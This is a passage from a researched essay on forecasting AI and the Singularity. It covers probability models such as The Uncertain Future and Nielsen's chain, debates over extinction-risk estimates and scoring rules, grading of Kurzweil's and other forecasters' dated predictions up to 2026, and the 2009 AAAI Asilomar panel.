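The program calculated the hardware term from how much computing a dollar buys, how much money the best-funded project has, and how much computing a brain needs. Kurzweil's dates assumed a budget of $1,000, but a project with $1 billion can buy a million times as much computing. Even with his higher estimate for the brain, by his formula, such a project would have enough hardware in 2013 instead of 2032.

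People might also build AI without copying the brain. *A6 Math* combines the two routes as independent events:

P(either) = P(copied) + P(other) − P(copied) × P(other)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that AI is possible, an 80% chance of enough hardware by 2030, and a 30% chance of enough knowledge of the brain. Multiplying these gives a 21.6% chance of AI copied from the brain by 2030. If the user gives the other route a 20% chance, the chance of AI by either route is about 37%. The program then allowed for disasters and brain enhancement.

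### Where the inputs came from

The tool helped people see what their own beliefs implied. Someone who puts the risk of a major nuclear war at 1% a year may not notice that this implies a 45% chance of one over the model's 60 years. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users gave less than half of their total probability to the future they had thought of as the main one. The tool could also help two people who disagreed about AI find out whether they differed over computer chips, brain science or war.

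*The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011) went further and promised "rigorous, scientific forecasts". Only the arithmetic was rigorous, because the program had no way to distinguish a well-informed answer from a wild guess.

The developers were more candid in The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*. They warned that users would be overconfident and would stay too close to the default answers. They admitted that the model treated a user's uncertainties as independent when they were not. If a working copy of a brain had to include every neuron, for instance, the project would need both more hardware and better brain scans.

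Assuming that the steps are independent can change the answer a lot. Suppose someone thinks that each of three necessary steps is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success, or hard, with a 10% chance. If the difficulty of each step is unrelated to the others, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If a single unknown fact makes all of them easy or all of them hard, the chance is 36.5%.

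The model was also least detailed about the kinds of AI for which detail was most needed. It divided the question of AI copied from the brain into several parts, but users entered a single guess for all other kinds. These include deep learning, now the dominant method, because its developers do not copy the architecture of a brain.

Experts could not have helped much with that guess. *How We're Predicting AI* examined 95 predictions and found that the experts contradicted one another and did no better than anyone else. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter*, staff told supporters to take any date for AI with "a large grain of salt" and to widen their ranges. That was good advice, but a user who followed it would get a graph on which AI might arrive in almost any decade. Such a graph is a reason not to be sure that AI is far off, but it is no reason to think that AI is close.

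### Nielsen's chain

The physicist Michael Nielsen made a much simpler calculation that anyone can check by hand. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, considered three events. A is that people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. B is that those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent. C is that this transforms the world beyond recognition. Each event requires the one before it, so:

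P(C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given B)

Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could defend, and chose 0.1 to 0.9 for each of the first two factors and 0.2 to 0.9 for the third. He reasoned that an estimate below 0.1 would require a deep insight into why the step must fail, and that nobody understood minds or machines well enough to have one. He thought people who gave estimates above 0.9 were ignoring the possibility of undiscovered obstacles. He also gave narrower ranges for people with moderate views.

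| | P(A) | P(B, given A) | P(C, given B) | P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen's lower limit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate lower limit | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Three factors of 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.7% |
| Moderate upper limit | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Nielsen's upper limit | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

If one person answers 0.3 at each of the three steps and another answers 0.9, their estimates differ by a factor of three at each step, but their final probabilities differ by a factor of 27. The calculation therefore cannot establish whether the Singularity is likely. Nielsen meant it mainly as a check on people who called the idea nonsense. They were implicitly claiming a very low probability, and he thought they would struggle to justify one below 0.2%.

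Readers of Nielsen's blog objected to his choice of steps. One pointed out that a reasonable person can argue for or against almost any step, so anyone can make the answer as small as they like by splitting the story into more steps and giving each a middling probability. Ten factors of 0.5, for example, give about 0.1%. Nielsen replied that splitting a step cannot change its probability, so the new factors must multiply to the original number. He argued that a sceptic who put four extra factors of 0.5 between building such machines and letting them operate freely would have to believe that people would keep the machines locked up more than 93% of the time, though people almost never restrict an important technology that way.

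Nielsen was right about the mathematics, but the reader found a real weakness in how people choose the numbers. Nielsen's range of 0.1 to 0.9 came from a general rule about ignorance, and the rule gives different results depending on how many steps someone divides the story into. A chain of steps can also make an outcome look too unlikely if it leaves out other ways to reach that outcome. Another reader noted that software of human intelligence could transform the world without step B, because people could copy it and run it fast.

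Another reader worried that the same reasoning would give a respectable probability to any strange claim, such as a teacup in space. Nielsen answered with Bertrand Russell's teapot, which he placed in orbit around Saturn. He could give it a tiny probability because he knew that few spacecraft had gone there and that engineers would have noticed the extra weight. He thought nobody had comparable knowledge to rule out AI.

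In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates later gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, allowing for uncertainty about each step, and warned that "means are misleading" in such calculations. For example, if the three steps that might each be easy or hard are independent, the average chance of success is 12.5%, but in half of the possible cases the chance is below 1%. The average is high mainly because in one of the eight cases every step is easy and the chance is 73%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the outcome still needs the average, since that case might be the real one.

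### False precision and Pascal's scams

In the 2007 discussion on Carrico's blog, "Utilitarian" asked an opponent who had called the movement's projections "extremely, extremely dubious" to put a number on them. The opponent asked what a number would do "except to provide a false sense of precision", but then offered "a fat zero" for the idea that a lone enthusiast might create an AI by accident over a Christmas holiday. "Utilitarian" agreed about the lone enthusiast, but thought a serious nonprofit project had a better chance. The request for a number helped show that they had been arguing partly about different claims.

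The complaint about precision is still valid. The 21.6% in The Uncertain Future's example came from three round guesses, so its decimal place is meaningless, and a range would have been more honest. But people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. In their answers to users, the website's developers pointed out that people crossing a road look out for cars but not for falling anvils, so they must think cars more probable, although they have never counted anvils. Similarly, a potential donor who gives the Institute nothing has made a decision about its warnings, whether or not they state a probability.

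The developers treated probabilities as betting odds, and pointed out that people whose odds break the rules of probability can lose money whatever happens. Someone who thinks AI is 60% likely to arrive by 2050, and also 60% likely not to arrive by then, would pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on each outcome, spending $1.20 to collect $1. This is a good argument for consistent odds, but consistent odds can still be inaccurate, since a person can be consistent whether they put the probability at 0.2% or 73%.

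The computer scientist Nick Szabo made a different objection in a blog post, which *Probability: Identifying Pascal Scams* (2013) reprinted in part. He used the name "Pascal's scams" for movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable events with enormous consequences. The name refers to the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justified belief in God. By simple arithmetic, a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion is worth $1 million of effort. But Szabo argued that when the evidence is poor, nobody can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-a-billion chance, which would be worth only $1.

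Szabo added that new evidence was as likely to lower such an estimate by some factor as to raise it by the same factor. But if the estimate is 1 in 1,000 and the factor is 100, equal chances of ending up at 1 in 10 and at 1 in 100,000 average about 5%. Anyone who expects this should already estimate 5%, not 1 in 1,000. Szabo did think that human bias made a downward revision more likely, but it would have to be a hundred times as likely as an upward one to keep the estimate at 1 in 1,000.

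Szabo confirmed that he meant Singularitarians, according to the LessWrong discussion *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*. One participant called this a terrible misrepresentation, saying that the Institute's staff had rejected such reasoning and argued that the danger was quite probable. Yudkowsky had already objected to the comparison in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy* (2009), arguing that people used it to dismiss arguments about large payoffs without checking whether the probabilities were small.

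That answers Szabo on the size of the risk. But others in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that a donation is useful only if the Institute's work is likely to avert the danger and nobody else would avert it anyway. One participant replied that nobody knew of anything that made the work hopeless, in the way that physics rules out a perpetual-motion machine. This is true, but it is a weak reason to donate, because the Institute's chance of making the difference could be tiny even if the danger is 10% likely.

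Critics who prefer tiny probabilities have to justify them too. A critic who says "one in a million" is claiming that only about one in a million equally confident statements would be wrong. Making a million statements at one a minute would take almost two years. Nielsen cited a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% sure they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. One-in-a-million confidence makes sense for a lottery, where everybody knows how many tickets there are. If Szabo was right that poor evidence cannot separate 1 in 1,000 from one in a billion, then critics could not be sure of the lower figure any more than his opponents could be sure of the higher one.

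### Extinction odds and public policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took up the dispute when governments began to pay attention to estimates of extinction from AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they largely agreed with the blogger Scott Alexander that giving a probability to a unique event is legitimate in principle, but they objected to using these particular numbers to restrict what people may do. They argued that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's guess does not provide one.

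Narayanan and Kapoor looked for a sound basis for estimates of extinction risk from AI and found none. An insurer can predict car accidents from past accidents to similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor called "feelings dressed up as numbers". They noted that expert estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

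Some modellers try to supply a theory by estimating how much computing a brain does. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that such estimates are shaky and don't indicate whether people would lose control of the machine. The Uncertain Future has both limits, because it used brain estimates and its calculation stopped at the arrival of human-level AI, so it never produced a probability of disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor also showed that an official may learn little from a probability estimate. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times too high for anyone they would call an optimist.

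Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare and unique events are useful in general and can inform policy. Hickman disclosed working for Metaculus, a forecasting website. A reader made a more specific objection under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk, and the reader asked how they could know that if the risk was so hard to estimate. This is a good question, because nobody can be confident that a restriction would make the danger worse without some way to estimate it.

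Another reader strengthened their case by pointing out that an official needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which requires comparing the risk with and without the policy. With carbon emissions, one can at least imagine companies making no effort to cut them. But AI companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that, so it is unclear what "no safety work" would mean.

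Some decisions don't need a precise probability. Suppose a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as a research programme that would certainly prevent it. The programme is worth paying for if the disaster is more than 0.1% likely, so someone whose estimate could be anything from 1% to 50% can still approve it. If the programme instead cost a tenth as much as the disaster, the disaster would have to be more than 10% likely, and the same person could not decide. Loose estimates may justify cheap precautions that have a good chance of working, but they are a poor basis for very expensive ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar conclusion from a different argument. They recommended policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the danger from AI turns out to be negligible.

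### Why nobody can grade these forecasts yet

People often trust a forecaster who cannot explain every number but has usually been right. One test is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 100 events, about 70 of them should happen. But calibration is not enough. In a place where it rains on half the days, someone who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

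The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Suppose there are four events, and only the first two happen. A forecaster who gives 50% to each scores 0.25. Another gives them 90%, 80%, 20% and 10%. The gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, and their squares average 0.025, a much better score because lower is better. But one confident mistake can worsen a score considerably, since giving 90% to an event that does not happen adds 0.81 to the total before averaging.

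Neither test works for human extinction, which can happen only once. If it happens, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. If it has not happened by the deadline, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01, one who said 1% scores 0.0001, and one who said one in a million scores almost zero. Anyone alive to compare the forecasts will find that the lowest number did best, even if 10% was the right estimate given the evidence at the time.

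A good record on ordinary events does not show that a forecaster can judge the probability of rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. With true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculated that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster was better. The one who never goes below 1% could exaggerate rare dangers ten-thousandfold without anyone noticing.

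The figure of a trillion depends on mixing rare events with common ones. The test would be much quicker with a set of similar rare dangers. If each had a 1% chance of happening, there would be only a 5% chance that none of 300 would happen, so seeing none would be strong evidence that 1% was too high. Insurers have sets like that, but nobody has 300 comparable cases of a civilisation building superintelligence.

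Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score, another common measure, gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster may prefer a higher number. In a note, however, they explained that the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the average of the probabilities they consider possible. When the range is very wide, this average can be far above a typical value, as in Bates's calculation, but it is still the right figure for a bet.

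Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful about forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on tests or effects on jobs, because these events happen often enough to build up a record. But it is hard to choose a milestone that matters. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. They accepted the figure but were not impressed, because the question defined human intelligence by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

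## Dated predictions compared with what happened

Enough time has passed to check some of the believers' dated forecasts and to begin checking the sceptics' claims. A fair comparison covers whether a predicted capability arrived, whether it arrived on time, and whether the forecaster gave the right reason. Kurzweil predicted in the 1980s that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, mainly by using fast hardware to examine enormous numbers of positions, which fits his argument about the falling cost of computing. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) also lists as accurate his prediction that a worldwide communication network would spread democracy and sweep away the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union did break up in 1991, but the World Wide Web did not reach the public until 1993, so he was probably wrong about the cause.

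### The believers' dates

Good's forecast was the first to reach its deadline. In a passage that Vinge quoted in 1993, Good called it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Forecasts made with just over 50% confidence should fail nearly half the time, so this one failure is weak evidence about Good's judgement.

A critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the later limit is still four years away. Vinge also predicted in his essay's summary that "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" would exist within thirty years, which means by 2023. This prediction is harder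 to judge. A defender could say that deep learning was already the means by then, and nobody can check this until someone builds such a machine or hits a limit.

He also described what failure would look like, which was unusual for a believer. If the brain was vastly more powerful than most people thought, or if machines could not think at all, he expected improvements in computer hardware to start levelling off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the design work. This levelling off did not happen, as the growth of Nvidia's chips since 2012 shows.

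Voss did much worse, as both of the deadlines he gave at the 2007 Singularity Summit, five years and ten, passed without the AI he predicted. If he meant 95% when he said "almost certainly" about the second, his Brier score for it is 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. Goertzel's estimate that about $5 million would turn his existing software into a Singularity is harder to grade because it depended on someone providing the money. Companies have since spent far more than that on AI without producing a Singularity, although they were not using his software.

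In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky also thought 2020 was the most realistic estimate for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. Neither happened. He later called all his work from those years obsolete, which is a good reason not to treat the dates as his considered view, but they still belong in his record. The Singularity Institute's 2004 forecast, "sometime in the next few years or decades", is too vague to grade.

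### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, made hundreds of specific statements about life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In January 2010, Anissimov listed seven of the predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil answered that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 would come true within a few years. By October he was counting 147 predictions, and he called 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

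Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute organised an independent check of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided them into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. He recruited the volunteers from LessWrong and a futurology forum, gave each the statements in a different random order, and allowed Kurzweil two extra years. He told them to ignore how obvious a prediction was, but not to give an ambiguous one the benefit of the doubt. A second group, working through the volunteering website Youtopia, separately graded all but one of the statements. After 2019 had passed, Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 people and 105 statements.

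| Graders | Year predicted | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

(The remaining statements were partly correct, in Kurzweil's own gradings, or undecidable, in the others.)

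Much of the disagreement between Kurzweil and the volunteers is over what ordinary words mean. He had written that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he defended this by pointing to phones in shirt pockets and music players clipped to sleeves. He counted three-dimensional chips as "commonly used" in 2009, yet he cited analysts who expected one important kind to reach only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. He had a better case on telephones that translate speech. He said none were on sale in June 2009, but several applications had appeared by December.

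John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, showed the problem with such generous readings in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). In 2005 Kurzweil had told an audience that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be so small that people would wear them. Taken literally, this was false. If he meant only that people would carry phones and other small devices with processors, it was already true when he said it, so under that reading he predicted almost nothing.

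The percentages also depend on how a grader divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true, which makes Kurzweil 50% accurate on roads. Graded as a single prediction about intelligent roads, it would be false. Dividing the text can also lower the score, since one wrong assumption may make four connected statements false when Kurzweil would have counted them as one.

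Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". His readers asked what chance meant here, and nobody had a good answer. A random statement about the future is nearly always false, but anyone can raise their score by predicting that most roads will stay as they are. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu graded several well-known forecasters. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, largely because Caplan makes very conservative predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. Luu gave Kurzweil 7%, using a list of predictions from Wikipedia instead of Armstrong's. He gave the physicist and popular science writer Michio Kaku 3%, so Kurzweil's low score does not make him unusually bad for a futurist.

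One failed prediction Luu examined bears on the promise of very long lives. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would be gaining more than a year every year within ten years. At that rate, a person's remaining life expectancy would never run out. Luu found that the real gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Gains had not reached the predicted rate by 2011, and by 2016 Kurzweil expected them to reach it by 2029.

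All 34 graders agreed on five statements in Kurzweil's list for 2019, and judged all five false. Each concerned lifelike virtual contact between people, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images or a fully convincing sense of touch. Kurzweil had also expected computers to run on carbon nanotubes, but manufacturers still use silicon. The software predictions had done much better, as a reader of Armstrong's first grading noticed in 2020. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation in everyday conversation had arrived, mostly in the previous few years, and neural networks were in wide use. Few people in 1999 would have expected this from the translation programs then available.

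Some of the software Kurzweil had placed in 2009 was therefore about ten years late. Readers suggested that he might be right about the technology but a decade too early, or that everything takes twice as long as he thinks. The first guess moves his 2029 forecast to 2039, while the second doubles the thirty years from 1999 and moves it to 2059. Most of his statements also stay true once they become true, so his score should rise with time even if his method has no merit. A prediction can also come true for a different reason than the forecaster expected. The graders marked his prediction that most meetings and most teaching would happen at a distance as false for 2019, but it came true in many places in 2020 because of a pandemic.

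Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. In 2002 he bet $20,000 on it with Mitchell Kapor, a pioneer of personal-computer software. Only Kurzweil can win before the deadline. His side looks far stronger now than it did in 2002, because chatbots can talk fluently about almost anything. But a chatbot would have to do more than fool someone for a few minutes to win the bet. Under the rules, three judges each question the machine and several people for two hours apiece, and the machine has to do well against the human contestants.

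### What the sceptics committed themselves to

In 2008, *IEEE Spectrum* asked a group of well-known scientists and technologists when the Singularity would occur. The psychologist Steven Pinker gave the firmest sceptical answer, "Never, ever." Events could refute this prediction but never confirm it, because the Singularity might always happen later.

In his essay for IEEE Spectrum, Zorpette said that a 25-year timetable for computer consciousness grossly overestimated the speed of progress. That timetable ends in 2033, but nobody may be able to judge his prediction even then, because there is no agreed test for whether a computer is conscious. He also wrote that someone obsessed with death would not be excited by "a computer blinking into consciousness 400 years from now". He chose that figure to show why believers preferred early dates, and did not say that he expected a conscious machine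 in the 2400s.

The magazine also had trouble recording what its subjects believed. Bostrom complained that its guide to the debate labelled him a true believer who expected the Singularity within 30 years. The guide correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. He could have held that view and still expected superintelligence by 2038, but the quotation does not support the label. Anyone grading his predictions by the label would be scoring a forecast he had not made.

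Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that if forced to guess "at gunpoint", he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises. He was not convinced that the Singularity would arrive by 2045, or even by 2300. His main reason came from his own field, where people can state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how to solve it. He had learned to look for an easier question that must be answered first, and to avoid estimating how long the original one would take. He thought that even the greatest mathematicians had been unable to judge how far they were from proving Fermat's Last Theorem or the Poincaré conjecture.

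That is a good argument for not giving a date, but it doesn't support "centuries or millennia" any better than "soon". Yudkowsky made this point in a comment under the post, telling Aaronson that he was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a hundred years off and when they were five years off. Another commenter, Michael Vassar, could think of essentially no goal that people had reached through millennia of steady effort.

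Most of the other critics gave no date. In 2008 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that he preferred a world in which computers were "still very very stupid", according to Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future* (2008). He thought that if Kurzweil's ideas came true, they would mean the end of human life. In the *Spectrum* report, Koch and Tononi proposed testing a machine for consciousness by asking it to describe a picture, including the objects in it, how they were arranged and what was happening. They wrote that no program came close to doing this and called image understanding one of the great unsolved problems of AI. Their remark was accurate in 2008 and was not a forecast, but a reader who took it to mean that the ability was far away would have been badly misled, because AI systems now describe photographs routinely.

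Critics who avoid dates have an advantage when records are compared. Kurzweil's 172 statements gave opponents dozens of errors to quote, whereas a critic who says only that the believers are dreaming has no date to get wrong. Even scoring yearly probabilities would favour the sceptic for a long time. Suppose forecasters give the chance each year that human-level AI will arrive in the coming year, and it arrives in the twentieth. A sceptic who says 1% every year ends with an average Brier score of 0.049 (lower is better), and a believer who says 10% every year ends with 0.050. The sceptic narrowly wins, despite giving the event a tenth of the believer's probability in the year it happened. After nineteen years, just before the event, the sceptic's lead would have looked much larger.

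A few sceptics also made predictions that could be proved wrong. In 2012, Modis forecast a limit on transistors per processor, which Nvidia had passed by 2022. Brooks, who had written for the *Spectrum* report, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel on 1 January 2018, with dates running to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) explains that he grades them every year. Like Kurzweil, he grades his own predictions, but he set out the dates beforehand so that anyone can check the grades.

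Some of the critics have since shifted their positions. Aaronson took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Some safety work concerns present systems, so this alone doesn't show that he had abandoned his guess, but one would not expect it of someone who thought the subject could wait for centuries. Hofstadter went further, saying in a 2023 podcast interview that recent progress in AI had undermined some of his core beliefs and that he found it frightening. Horgan's position changed less. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he looked back on his 2008 interview with Yudkowsky and still listed Yudkowsky's views among the things he was astonished that smart people believed.

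### The database of predictions

Individual records may reflect luck or an unfair choice of examples, so the Singularity Institute commissioned a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI*. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year by taking the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. He used his own judgement for phrases such as "during this century". This made the predictions comparable, but it meant that he recorded a prediction of AI "within 100 years" as AI in about 50 years.

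The two researchers then tested two popular theories about why people choose the dates they do. One is the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters place AI near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Zorpette's suspicion about conveniently early dates was a version of this. The researchers could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those dates fell within five years of the expected death. A later analysis by AI Impacts, *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, found a correlation of −0.017 between a forecaster's age and the number of years they expected until AI. If people were timing AI to save themselves, older forecasters should have given clearly shorter waits. The theory therefore fails for forecasters as a group, although the hope of survival may still influence some of them.

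The other theory, that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, fit the predictions better. Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed it between 16 and 25 years ahead. A forecaster who chooses that distance can say that the work matters now, and will probably have retired before the predicted date. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found further support when it compared predictions made before and after 2000. The two groups gave similar waits, whereas the later forecasters should have given shorter ones if everybody had expected AI around the same date. This is not strong evidence, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. The six forecasters who wrote before 1980 were clearly more optimistic, and all expected AI in less than 30 years.

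Armstrong and Sotala's most striking finding, that experts and amateurs made almost identical predictions, was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person reached the prediction, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as an amateur, and a journalist who relied on a researcher's opinion could count as an expert. Brooks, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

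The predicted dates varied with the forecasters' occupations. AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, which left 65 predictions. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working on human-level AI, 2051 for other AI researchers, about 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everybody else. The groups were small. The largest had sixteen people, and the futurists and everybody else had six each. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* offers two explanations. People who work on human-level AI may know something others don't, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. The database cannot distinguish between these explanations, because almost none of the dates had arrived. Fifteen had passed by 2012, and those failed predictions had looked much like the ones still open.

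The collection also has a bias that sorting can't remove, because people who expect AI in ten years are more likely to write about it than people who expect it in two hundred. AI Impacts (2015) gives the example of ten writers who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and a researcher will record their dates. The rest will describe a world without AI, and their implied predictions will go unrecorded.

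For example, Kapor and Kurzweil bet the same sum on opposite outcomes, but the database recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. AI Impacts corrected such cases where it could. By comparing the database with surveys, which also include people who would never have volunteered a date, it estimated that the dates in public statements are early by less than a decade.

### The predictions and AI in December 2026

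AI systems now hold long conversations, write working programs and have solved open problems in mathematics. Aaronson had used problems of that kind to show how hard it is to foresee the path ahead. By the start of 2026, METR's time horizon for the best model had reached about five hours of expert work, and METR's November estimate suggests that AI is now speeding up research at Anthropic. But in Epoch AI's October test, the two models that had not seen the human training method fell far short of it.

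These results all fall short of a general machine that exceeds people in virtually every domain, so Vinge's event has not clearly happened. But his limit of 2030 looks far more reasonable than it did in 2008, when Horgan and Aaronson were dismissing such dates. Aaronson's guess extends centuries ahead, but it has already done badly, because in eighteen years AI has gone from failing to describe a photograph to helping to design its successors. Kurzweil was wrong about most of the details of 2019 but may still be right about 2029, since that forecast concerns conversation and software, where his record is best. Many of his failures concerned virtual reality, new materials and medicine.

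It is harder to tell whether anyone was right for the right reason. A date alone shows little about a forecaster's method, so *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined the arguments behind five well-known claims, including Kurzweil's and two by sceptical philosophers. Vinge based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. Deep learning turns more computing power into better performance, so he and Kurzweil were right that cheaper computing would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky underrated its importance when he wrote in his comment to Aaronson that Moore's Law would be useless for AI.

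Raw hardware speed was a poor predictor of when human-level AI would arrive, though. Horgan's article in the *Spectrum* report gave a rough estimate of 10 quadrillion operations a second for the brain, and said that supercomputers would pass this within a decade if the trend continued. Japan's K computer did so in 2011, and nothing like human-level AI appeared that year. Vinge had allowed for such a delay. He expected many false starts with the software, so intelligent machines would come only when hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. Kurzweil expected engineers to find the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, but they found it mainly by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data.

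## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

In 2007 the blog commenter "Utilitarian" asked for a professional study of what AI researchers believed. A year later the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, began something close to one. Others have since polled thousands of researchers and had specialists debate forecasters with unusually good records.

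### The panel at Asilomar

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then AAAI's president, convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 members listed by AAAI were leading AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and the driverless-car pioneer Sebastian Thrun. None came from the Singularity Institute. After months of discussion by phone and email, most of the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the safety of genetic engineering.

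Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One of the panel's three subgroups thought that the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt on radical outcomes and overlooked more practical matters. The subgroup suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

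The interim report, which is a few pages long, doesn't include that rationale. The chairs wrote that the final report had not yet come out, and in 2026 AAAI's page about the panel still linked only to the interim report and some slides from a 2009 briefing. The critics had complained about missing steps in the believers' arguments, but the experts published their own conclusion with hardly any argument. They also gave no dates or probabilities, so nobody can score their predictions.

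The closest thing to a reason is a remark that AI scientists found the pace of progress "somewhat disappointing". Slow progress was a fair reason to expect superintelligence late, but it has no bearing on what such a machine would do. Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", which makes it odd that there was already a plan to reassure the public about one. The chairs expected technical work to clarify how likely one was.

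Not all the members were comfortable. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on pace and control, later told a correspondent that many people had supported the wording about comfort. But he thought an AI chain reaction in the next few decades "should not be dismissed", and said he was trying his hardest to make one happen.

The panel judged nearer-term dangers well. It warned that criminals and hostile governments might one day use AI to build more capable malware, and it urged research on defences before anyone tried. Carrico had also taken malicious software seriously.

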